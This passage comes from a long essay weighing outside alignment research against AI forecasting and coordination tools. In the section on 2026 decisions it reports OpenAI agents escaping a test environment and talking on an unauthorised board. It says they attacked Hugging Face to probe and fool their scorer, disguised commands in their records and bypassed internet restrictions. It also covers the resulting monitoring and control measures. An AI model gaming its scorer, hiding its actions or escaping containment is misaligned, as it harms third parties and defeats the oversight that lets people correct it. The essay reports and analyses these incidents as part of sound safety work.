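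The ten problems in the study were much easier to check because public tests already existed for them. The study's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made the result sound more general than it was by leaving out an important limit, that the failures were "well-characterized".

### What would be left for human outsiders?

If the engineer planned to spend two years improving small public models' scores on existing tests, she should probably let AI do most of the work, since it is already good at this. She could direct the work instead. Anthropic has released the software that runs its automated researchers. At $4 an hour each, not counting the cost of chips, a $1 million grant would pay for about 28 of them to work continuously for a year.

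Some people therefore want a separate organisation to automate safety research outside the laboratories. It could serve many small groups whose ideas a laboratory would ignore, and it would work apart from teams trying to make models more powerful. Sceptics reply that this work depends unusually heavily on computing power and the best models, so people who want to do it should join a laboratory. Automated researchers make outsiders more productive, but laboratories can run many more of them and use better models.

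#### Deciding what to measure

The automated researchers needed good tests, and when they optimised for just one test, their methods did not generalise. Many of the public tests, including HarmBench (resistance to jailbreaks) and MASK (honesty under pressure), came from outside the frontier laboratories. If a person discovers a new kind of failure and builds a reliable test for it, every automated researcher can now work on that failure.

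Chen and colleagues suggest several projects of this kind. Researchers could turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test that models do not recognise as a test. They could also train a system on records of earlier generations of models to predict which failures the next generation will have. Both projects seem suitable for outsiders, though AI will probably help with them too. The most dangerous failures may also appear first in models that only insiders can use.

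Published research also seems to help the automated researchers. Their score on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7% when the initial literature survey was removed. Each version was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, an outsider's paper could be useful even if no human at a laboratory read it.

#### Work that is hard to check

Some alignment questions, such as how to tell whether a model is revealing everything it knows, have no test that an AI could optimise for. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that these questions will matter a great deal if laboratories are in a hurry, since the laboratories may then hand AIs nearly all the work of making later systems safe. Those AIs would need to be good at messy, conceptual work that people can't effectively check.

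Redwood Research hopes that the first AI systems would not have to be perfect. If they were sufficiently wise and well aligned, they could make their successors wiser and better aligned, and so on. If they fell short, each generation might pass its mistakes to the next. The essay expresses fair confidence that something like the good outcome is possible, but uncertainty about how hard it would be to reach.

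Outsiders could help by doing conceptual research now and by finding ways to test an AI's judgement where feedback is poor. They would have to do much of this before the handover to AI, because human work might be too slow to matter soon afterwards. The tests would also help people who want trustworthy AI advisers, so outsiders wouldn't have to choose entirely between direct technical work and AI for epistemics and coordination.

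But conceptual work by humans is hard to check too. A funder may not be able to tell a deep idea from an appealing mistake, and outsiders often share the same assumptions. Transformer quotes researchers who fear that the study of scheming could repeat the errors of scientists who tried to teach language to apes about 50 years ago and often saw what they hoped to see. The researchers worry that a small, close group of authors who already expect dangerous AI may likewise read too much into a model's behaviour.

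#### Independence and access

Outsiders have a clearer advantage when people need to trust the tester, because a laboratory might understate a model's dangerous abilities to avoid regulation or exaggerate them to attract attention. Outside scrutiny may also make insiders' beliefs more accurate, because a team that expects experts to examine its safety claims has more reason to make sure it can defend them.

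Many outsiders are less independent than this suggests. Transformer reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier laboratories, and people in the field often share homes, friends and partners with laboratory staff. A government might reasonably want a second evaluation from somebody without these ties, though the ties don't prove that an evaluation is biased.

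Testers also depend on laboratories for access, and a laboratory could withdraw it after an unwelcome report. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing methods that others can repeat, but repeating a test of an unreleased model also requires access.

One proposal is for laboratories to share their unreleased models and internal results with outside researchers who own no shares in them and answer to another employer. METR and Redwood Research had some access of this kind when they investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Such arrangements could remove much of the insiders' advantage in evaluations and audits. They would do less for alignment research, because outsiders would still need someone at the laboratory to build their methods into its models.

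## What changed decisions about frontier AI in 2026?

Several decisions in 2026 slowed frontier AI or opened it to inspection, including the promise to let evaluators work inside the laboratories. These decisions provide a rough test of both routes, because the people who changed course usually explained why.

- 18 August: OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks.
- 31 August: Anthropic discloses pauses of its own.
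- 12 September: Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for slower progress and promises to embed outside evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promises the same.
- 25 September: The United States and China announce a dialogue on AI. By the same day, OpenAI has paused most work on its most capable models.
- 28 September: News breaks that OpenAI has shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.
- 29 September: AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House.
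- 15 October: Anthropic announces that METR staff have started work inside the company.
- 16 November: OpenAI signs agreements with four evaluators.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing whether AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit known software flaws. Hundreds of the agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

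OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the attack and to preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August after introducing new safety requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

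Along with the pause, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments and extended its monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the monitors flag an apparent serious breach, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These measures are all technical, but OpenAI does not say how much of the research behind them came from outsiders, and it does not credit outside testers with the evidence about Astra.

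OpenAI had some of the relevant information before the attack. According to its technical report on the incident, its agents had found an unexpected way to communicate with each other in May, and in early July they compromised a shared software system and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. The warnings alone did not lead to a pause, which came only after an attack on another company.

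### What did the outside investigators add?

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to fool the software that scored them.

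In July OpenAI reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR later concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they predicted that the scorer would check the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had apparently not set up such a check.

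The difference affects what a laboratory should fix, because better protection for the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them. The investigators also found that agents had disguised some commands in about 7% of the records they evaluated, though only on a small scale. A company that relies on those records to catch misbehaviour needs to know this.

OpenAI set limits on the investigation. It chose the period under study and could remove confidential information from the published report, although METR judged that OpenAI had removed nothing important without a note in the report. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents or OpenAI's plans for preventing another. METR also says it worries that companies might stop inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

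METR published its report on 26 August, so publication can't have caused the pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August. But the investigators first arrived on 29 July and gave OpenAI private reports during their work. OpenAI also based its account partly on that work. The investigators may have influenced the new safeguards, though neither organisation's account shows that they did.

### Anthropic's change of position

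Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, but it withdrew that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic still insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

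In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* had reported that Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during badly configured tests.

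On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

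Amodei linked his description of the swarm as "a fanatically devoted collective" to METR's report. This is the clearest sign in 2026 that an outside technical finding affected the argument over slowing down. But it is hard to know how much difference the report made, because Amodei had known about the attack since July and OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR.

He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents, so he did not think anyone could have used the extra time well. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His case for slowing down therefore depends on technical researchers having useful work to do in that time.

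Other people's earlier actions had also contributed. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, points to Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's public resignation and the summer's hacks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Such a company might gain from a slowdown that kept its rivals behind, whatever its head believed.

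### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI stopped work again in September, saying it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, the pause followed misbehaviour by OpenAI's own agents.

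The company then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. This is good evidence that a safety test can delay a valuable product. But the tests were internal, so it is weak evidence of what the engineer could achieve from outside.

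### Can outsiders check the promises?

Amodei proposed that each frontier laboratory embed outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He called the evaluators the key step for "verifiability", because they could see whether a company was keeping its commitments, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

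Embedded evaluators do both technical and coordination work, because they test models and check whether a laboratory has kept its promise to slow down. But human researchers do this checking, so it can begin without AI inspectors.

Altman agreed at once that OpenAI would adopt the idea. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, backed pacing too, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That is a much smaller commitment, because models can do harm before they are released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before the main model involved had been released.

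More than 100 researchers and others quickly set out what would make such evaluations credible. Under AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), evaluators would keep full editorial control and do no other significant business with the companies. The companies would embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.

The companies did not accept all this at first. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that their secrets would reach rivals through the evaluators. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

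Ten days later Anthropic gave METR much of what the open letter had asked for. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. But Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports at first from evaluators it hasn't worked with before.

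OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements give less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

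For the engineer, this is some of the best evidence that outsiders can matter. A few nonprofits had spent years learning to test models and were ready when laboratories suddenly wanted credible outside testers. But METR has only six places at Anthropic under the arrangement, and the laboratories still decide whom to admit. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. An engineer who joins an evaluator would have to improve its work, since adding to its staff would not be enough.

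### What did governments agree to?

The companies that signed the White House accord pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) recounts. The accord is voluntary and does not include a slowdown. President Trump praised the companies for policing themselves, and he had already rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto.

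The agreement with China was also modest. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The US government calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but only because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence" for all AI. The Chinese government calls it an AI dialogue.

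The July attack may have made a channel for incidents look more useful. But the White House announced the channel among the results of a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, so ordinary diplomacy could explain it just as well. China publicly welcomed the dialogue (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026), although it had dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook" earlier that month.

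Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither country could therefore point to a text if the other later denied the promise, or check whether the other was keeping it.

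Public argument continued but did not change the American government's position. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning against handing society over to AI, and a member of Congress used it to call for a ban on superintelligence. The same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require embedded evaluators, set "speed limits" to prevent fully recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

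### Did AI tools play any part?

There is no documented case of an AI forecaster, deliberation system, negotiator or treaty inspector influencing any of these decisions. OpenAI did not mention one when it explained its August pause, and none appears in the reported reasons for the other decisions. Somebody may have used one privately, since staff at AI companies have access to capable models, and an executive who asked one for advice before a board meeting would have little reason to announce it.

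AI did help to establish the facts about the attack. The METR and Redwood investigators had about 1,300 extremely long records of agents' work, more than three people could have read in the time available. They delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their classifier was so bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with records that they merged the two categories.

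The investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits, and OpenAI gave the researchers unusually high limits on how fast they could use its systems, so OpenAI's models presumably did much of the reading about what OpenAI's agents had done. This was sensible because the investigators were experts who knew these tools made mistakes. A minister's staff would find it harder to notice when such a tool had misread a document.

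The investigation was technical work, but supporters of AI for epistemics can reasonably count it as an early success for the general idea. An outsider who had built a reliable system for reading millions of pages of agents' records would have found eager users in August.

### How each side can read the record

Sceptics of the tools can point out that the laboratories slowed down when their models did something alarming or failed a safety test. The remedies were better isolation, monitoring and alignment training, and the outsiders who gained influence were technical evaluators. Good forecasts were available by then, but nobody is known to have changed a decision because of one. Trump refused to slow the industry even after hearing warnings from the heads of the leading companies, whom he had more reason to take seriously than a forecasting website.

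Within direct technical work, this reading favours investigations, evaluations and audits much more than the experiments the engineer had planned. No laboratory publicly credited its change of course to an alignment method that an outsider had developed on small models. A large share of the credit also belongs to insiders, since OpenAI's internal tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra and its own staff carried out the pauses.

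Supporters can reply that the year's decisions went furthest where one company could act alone. Anthropic could invite METR in without asking anyone. Amodei's second and third steps, which need rivals to trust each other, had produced little by the end of November. Anthropic was reportedly reluctant to pause without a lead, which is the problem that Alder and Birch face. A trusted way to check a rival's training might have made a longer pause possible. Companies that agree on a slower pace may also need legal permission, because such an agreement can look like a cartel.

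Supporters can add that people made the year's most important forecasts without much help. Amodei's estimate that a swarm might threaten the entire internet in six to twelve months was central to his case, but he published it without a track record and without explaining how he reached it. A well-tested forecaster with no financial stake could have given ministers a second opinion.

The supporters' explanation of the failed talks is plausible, but the public statements only partly support it. Amodei named verification as one challenge of reaching an agreement with China. But Trump said he wanted to win, and Beijing suspected the United States of trying to hold China back. Better inspections alone would not have resolved either objection, although they might have made a deal more attractive to undecided officials.

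Companies' public statements are a poor guide to why they changed their decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, so each had reason to describe its pauses as prudent, and an incident is easier to cite than pressure from staff or fear of regulation. Several possible causes also occurred within weeks of each other. OpenAI might still have paused because of Astra if the attack hadn't happened, and Amodei might have written much the same essay without METR's report.

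The tools also had little opportunity to influence decisions. AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench only around July, the month of the attack, and the AI inspector was still a proposal. METR, by contrast, had published measurements of frontier models for years and already had working relationships with the laboratories. Even an excellent new forecaster would have had only a few weeks to earn the trust METR had before OpenAI decided to pause.

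## What would each route have to show, and how can an outsider compare them?

The engineer can't learn from one year's decisions what two years of her own work would achieve, so she has to estimate it. She can multiply the chances that each step succeeds, the amount that success would lower the risk of catastrophe, and the share of that reduction that would not have happened without her. The table shows this calculation for the forecasting adviser and for an alignment method that she develops on small public models. All the numbers are illustrative and were chosen to make the two jobs equal, so that the effect of changing one number is easy to see.

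| Forecasting adviser | Value | Alignment method | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives better answers | 0.5 | She finds a method that works | 0.2 |
| Someone with power uses it | 0.1 | It also works on frontier models | 0.5 |
| That person decides differently | 0.2 | A laboratory adopts it | 0.5 |
| Reduction in risk if so | 5 points | Reduction in risk if so | 1 point |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 0.3 | Share that would not have happened anyway | 0.3 |
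| Expected reduction | 0.015 points | Expected reduction | 0.015 points |

The adviser's reduction in risk is larger because changing one decision, such as getting a laboratory to delay automating its research, could affect many dangers at once, while an alignment method usually fixes one kind of failure.

A reduction of 0.015 percentage points is about one chance in 6,700 of preventing a catastrophe. If 2,000 people did equally useful work and their contributions simply added up, they would lower the risk by 30 percentage points. These numbers probably overstate the impact of both jobs, and the comparison between the jobs is more useful than the totals.

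### Changing one number at a time

A fast takeoff could leave officials no time to adopt the adviser. If the chance that someone with power uses it fell from 0.1 to 0.02, the adviser's value would fall to 0.003 points, a fifth of the alignment method's. An engineer who thought fast and slow takeoffs equally likely would average the adviser's values in the two cases and get 0.009 points.

But a fast takeoff could also leave a laboratory too busy to try her alignment method. If the chance of adoption fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the method would also be worth 0.003 points, and the two jobs would be equal again. Anyone who cites takeoff speed against the tools should therefore check how it affects direct technical work too.

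The alignment method's value depends heavily on what insiders would do without her. If they would do nearly all the same work, the last factor might be 0.01 instead of 0.3, and the method's value would fall to 0.0005 points, a thirtieth of the adviser's. This is a serious possibility if she works on public tests that automated researchers can already optimise for, but less likely if she discovers a failure that nobody has thought to test for.

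The adviser has a similar weakness. If a laboratory's ordinary chatbot would soon forecast just as well, the adviser's last factor might be 0.05, and the adviser would be worth 0.0025 points.

The engineer can't measure any of these numbers precisely. If each of the ten is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are unrelated, her comparison of the two jobs will typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. A calculation that made one job look twice as good would therefore be a poor reason to choose that job. The calculation is more useful for finding a step that has almost no chance of succeeding, since skill at the other steps can't make up for that.

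### What the estimate leaves out

The formula can't produce a negative number, but both jobs can do harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the adviser gives officials worse answers than they would otherwise have had, and that they don't notice. If they are as likely to follow these answers as good ones, and doing so raises the risk by five points, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 × 0.3, or 0.003 points. The adviser's net value is then 0.012 points.

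An alignment method could do harm by making a model behave well only when it recognises a test. A laboratory might then release a dangerous model that it would otherwise have held back.

Better tools might also speed up AI in general. Coefficient Giving concluded in its *Request for Proposals* for projects on AI forecasting and sound reasoning that the benefits probably outweighed this risk, partly because it planned to spend relatively little. That reason will weaken if the field grows.

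The steps can also affect one another. A minister who helped to design the adviser would be more likely to use it and to act on its advice, so involving her early could raise two of the numbers. The formula also leaves out what the engineer could gain from a project that failed. She might learn how ministries buy software by running a forecasting start-up, or be hired by a laboratory after a research project.

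### What evidence does each route owe?

Each uncertain number in the table corresponds to something that supporters could try to show. For AI tools, they owe four kinds of evidence:

- The tool is accurate on hard strategic questions, such as what a rival laboratory would do if another paused. Good scores on oil prices and elections are not enough.
- People with power use it before they have made up their minds.
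- Someone makes a different decision because of it. Officials could write down what they intend to do before seeing the advice and again afterwards. An agency could go further and choose at random which decisions get the advice.
- It has a lead over what would arrive anyway. Developers could compare it with each new general-purpose model and publish how many months it stays ahead.

Outside technical researchers owe three:

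- The method transfers to frontier models. Someone with access has to try it on one and report the result even if it fails, as Anthropic did when its automated researchers' best method brought no significant improvement to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A laboratory adopts it and says which models it used the method on.
- Insiders would not have made the same contribution. This is the hardest to show, but automated researchers offer a rough test. Someone could give them all the earlier literature without the outsider's paper and see how long they take to find an equivalent method. If they need two days, the outsider has saved the laboratory little.

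#### Can a forecast change a decision?

An accurate forecast may not help people decide what to do. Coefficient Giving's example is a candidate whose chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, which has no clear implications for most people's choices. It prefers conditional forecasts, such as what a particular carbon tax would do to emissions. It also wanted tools that break vague questions about a policy's overall effect into measurable parts.

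One participant in a discussion about the value of forecasting thought that a bare probability, such as 63% on a narrow question, rarely influences senior leaders, who tend to think about a few plausible futures and the points at which they would have to make a decision. In this view, a forecast is more useful as part of a broader account of those futures, where leaders would also find it harder to ignore without anyone noticing. The participant thought funders had paid too much attention to accuracy, which is the easier problem. If that is right, the engineer should spend less time on her adviser's accuracy and more on how it presents its forecasts.

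A harsher critique, *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, argues that people's spending shows how little they value forecasts of important events. Prediction markets handle about $500 billion a year, but much of the betting is on things such as basketball players' performances and the price of bitcoin over the next five minutes. According to the critique, if forecasting were very useful, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters or to markets on important questions.

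This argument is reasonable evidence of what people will pay for, but weaker evidence of what would help. A good forecast of a catastrophe benefits millions of people who have no reason to pay for it individually. Forecasts were also slow and expensive until recently because people had to make them, so officials may use cheap ones more. Supporters can test that now by offering officials cheap forecasts.

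Before committing two years, the engineer could spend a month testing the weakest step in each chain. She could show ten officials a rough version of the adviser and see how many come back with a second question. She could also describe her research idea to a few laboratory employees and ask whether they would use it, though their answers may be too favorable because people tend to encourage work they don't have to do.

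### How do speed, politics and skill affect the choice?

Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in October 2025 that there might be a year or less between AI automating AI research and the arrival of uncontrollably powerful systems. In that time, AI companies would have to redirect huge amounts of AI labour from making AI smarter to alignment research, defence against biological and cyber attacks, and improving collective decisions. When they spoke, no major company had said what fraction of its AI labour it would redirect.

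Cotra's plan includes both technical work and tools for reasoning. Before that period begins, she wants people to focus on work that inherently takes a long time. This gives the engineer a reason to prefer work that AI can't compress into a few weeks, such as earning a ministry's trust or establishing an independent evaluator.

Cotra would also like laboratories to report the share of their internal code changes that AI both writes and reviews. A rapid rise in that share would suggest that AI was becoming more capable and that people were giving it more control. If the reports showed such a rise, the engineer could lower her estimate of how many officials will have time to adopt a new tool.

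Political will could raise or lower the tool's value. A government that wanted an international agreement might raise the chance of someone powerful using the tool from 0.1 to 0.3, and the chance of it changing a decision from 0.2 to 0.4. The tool would then be worth 0.09 points, six times as much as before. But such a government might also pay for the tool itself. If this lowered the last factor from 0.3 to 0.1, the tool would be worth only 0.03 points. The engineer would therefore do more good by finishing the tool before the government wants it, though that is also when funding will be hardest to find. Under less favourable politics, such as Greenblatt's Plan D, an alignment method that needs few resources might be more useful, because it could be used by the handful of worried employees at a laboratory.

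The engineer probably knows more about her own skills than about takeoff or politics. If she used to work in a ministry and could triple the chance that officials use her adviser, she would triple the adviser's value. If she is an unusually good researcher, she might instead triple her chance of finding an alignment method. When judging proposals for AI forecasting and reasoning tools, Coefficient Giving looked for qualifications such as experience with important decision-makers or a record of building widely used products. Skill at machine learning was useful but not the only qualification.

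### Where is the money, and where is it crowded?

Direct technical work receives far more philanthropic money than AI for epistemics and AI for coordination. In 2024, the largest funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and efforts to bring people into the field, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $351 million in 2025 and was on track in September to commit over $1 billion in 2026. A $160 million grant will support Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

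Other funders are growing too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists expected totals for 2026 that add up to about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025. Many of these figures are best guesses, some money is counted twice, and the totals include policy work. Governments also contribute. UK AISI set up the Alignment Project, which has announced its first 60 grants and has £27 million from a coalition that includes Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

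Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for AI for epistemics and coordination, but the known programmes are much smaller:

- Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. In February 2026, it announced that it was closing its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than planned.
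- The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, invited proposals on coordination and accountability. Manifund lists its typical grants as $30,000 to $100,000.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is mainly funded by the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier laboratories. These inspections need not use AI tools, but they could give an outsider's inspection system its first real users.

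Coefficient Giving has not abandoned the area entirely. In March, a notice from CSDE, a University of Washington research centre, still listed AI for epistemics among the subjects on which the funder would support courses, fellowships and conferences (*Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk*, 2026). One critic who welcomed the end of the Forecasting Fund still expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million in forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027.

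People often assume that the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the work already done. On this assumption, if one field had 50 times as much funding as another and both were equally promising, an extra dollar would do 50 times as much good in the smaller one. This favours the tools, but only if they are as promising as direct technical work. A funder that closes a programme may know something discouraging about it, or may prefer to judge the same proposals elsewhere.

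The engineer can also offer labour, and a field can have plenty of money but too few good people. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations, describes "top talent" as the bottleneck. Coefficient Giving's September update says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A funder recruiting people has reason to emphasise this, but its large budget makes the claim easy to believe. It also wants some of its strongest grantees to spend more on computing power and pay higher salaries.

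For one person, then, the funding gap makes each job easier in some ways and harder in others. She would probably find it easier to get paid for alignment research, and the money could pay for automated researchers as well as her salary. But she would be a smaller part of a larger field, and would have to find something that hundreds of well-paid people and their AI systems had missed. As a tool-builder, she would have fewer competitors among nonprofits, but she might spend much of her two years looking for money.

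The comparison can depend on which problems companies will fix for commercial reasons. Coefficient Giving expects companies to reduce obvious factual errors and make research assistants more reliable because customers will notice if they don't. It expects subtler errors and biases to survive because they don't hurt sales. An outsider has less competition if she works on those, for instance by testing whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. She also has less competition if she researches failures that rarely annoy a lab's customers.

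### Which questions can wait for better AI?

The engineer could also ask whether anyone needs an answer before AI can help find it. *Which questions can't we punt?* argues that people who study AI strategy should concentrate on decisions that will arise early in the transition. AI will eventually greatly increase humanity's capacity for such research, so an hour of human work on a later problem could turn out to be worth very little. The article puts the end of the early period a month or two after this capacity reaches 100 times today's level. Its guess is that this will happen in about five years, though it could be anywhere from 1.5 to 15.

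The article recommends postponing most work on aligning superintelligent systems, on dividing up galaxies, and on laws for living alongside superintelligence. It assumes by default that a question about the later period can wait, unless there is a good reason to work on it now. It still recommends a little early work on questions that can probably wait, in case that judgement is wrong.

Plenty of technical safety work passes this test. Researchers could study the dangers of AI systems weaker than superintelligence, or try to build systems reliable enough to trust with the harder problems that come later. Questions about AI for epistemics and coordination also pass, such as which kinds of thinking to automate first and how to help people cooperate without making secret collusion easier. The argument therefore favours projects from either route that affect the next few years or improve AI's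 ability to help with the remaining work.

#### What if the help never comes?

One commenter replied that uncertainty makes this argument much less decisive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will do almost none. Human work on the question today is then worth about half what it would be if no AI help were coming. If the chance of help is 90%, it is worth about a tenth.

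Halving a project's value may not change anyone's choice, because a person's best project of one kind is often more than twice as good as their best project of another. The engineer should therefore treat the prospect of AI help as one factor in her choice, not as a reason to rule out whole subjects. If she had put the last factor for her alignment method at 0.3 when considering only human competitors, a 50% chance of overwhelming AI help would reduce that factor to about 0.15 and the method's value to about 0.0075 points.

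The same reasoning applies to the field as a whole. If extra work is worth less in proportion to how much people have already done, they should do half as much on a question with a 50% chance of becoming redundant as on an equally important one with no such chance. With a 90% chance, they should do a tenth as much, which is still considerably more than a token effort. The commenter admitted that the calculation assumes AI will provide either an overwhelming amount of help or none, when it might provide a moderate amount.

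One of the article's authors accepted the arithmetic but thought the discount might be the wrong approach. Work on a question that AI could later answer matters only in the worlds where AI doesn't answer it in time. People should therefore ask how much they could achieve in those worlds, which will probably be in worse shape. The author was unsure whether people have more influence there or elsewhere. It might also be possible to get AI's help in time, which is an argument for building good AI advisers early.

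They also disagreed about how confident anyone could be that AI would help. The author thought the chance could easily exceed 90% for some questions, just as people before the Industrial Revolution could have expected much more thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. The commenter thought such confidence was rarely justified, because outsiders might not have access to the best AI, people might need time to absorb an idea before acting on it, and AI might become very good at engineering while remaining poor at philosophy.

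The commenter's reasons are persuasive because each describes a way powerful AI could exist without helping the right person in time. But they are stronger for some projects than for others. A laboratory could give automated researchers a well-defined alignment problem as soon as they were good enough, whereas a minister would need time to get used to an adviser. Another reader made a similar point about pandemic defences, which need equipment and organisations as well as ideas.

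Another reason to do some work that AI will eventually do better is that people who have tried to answer a question themselves have a better idea of what a good answer looks like and how to automate the search for one. Similarly, knowing how to do a job helps when hiring someone for it.

### What work would serve both routes?

Redwood Research argues that AI systems will need good judgement as well as alignment before people can safely hand them most of the work on AI risk. Good judgement about strategy is also largely what supporters of AI for epistemics want from an adviser.

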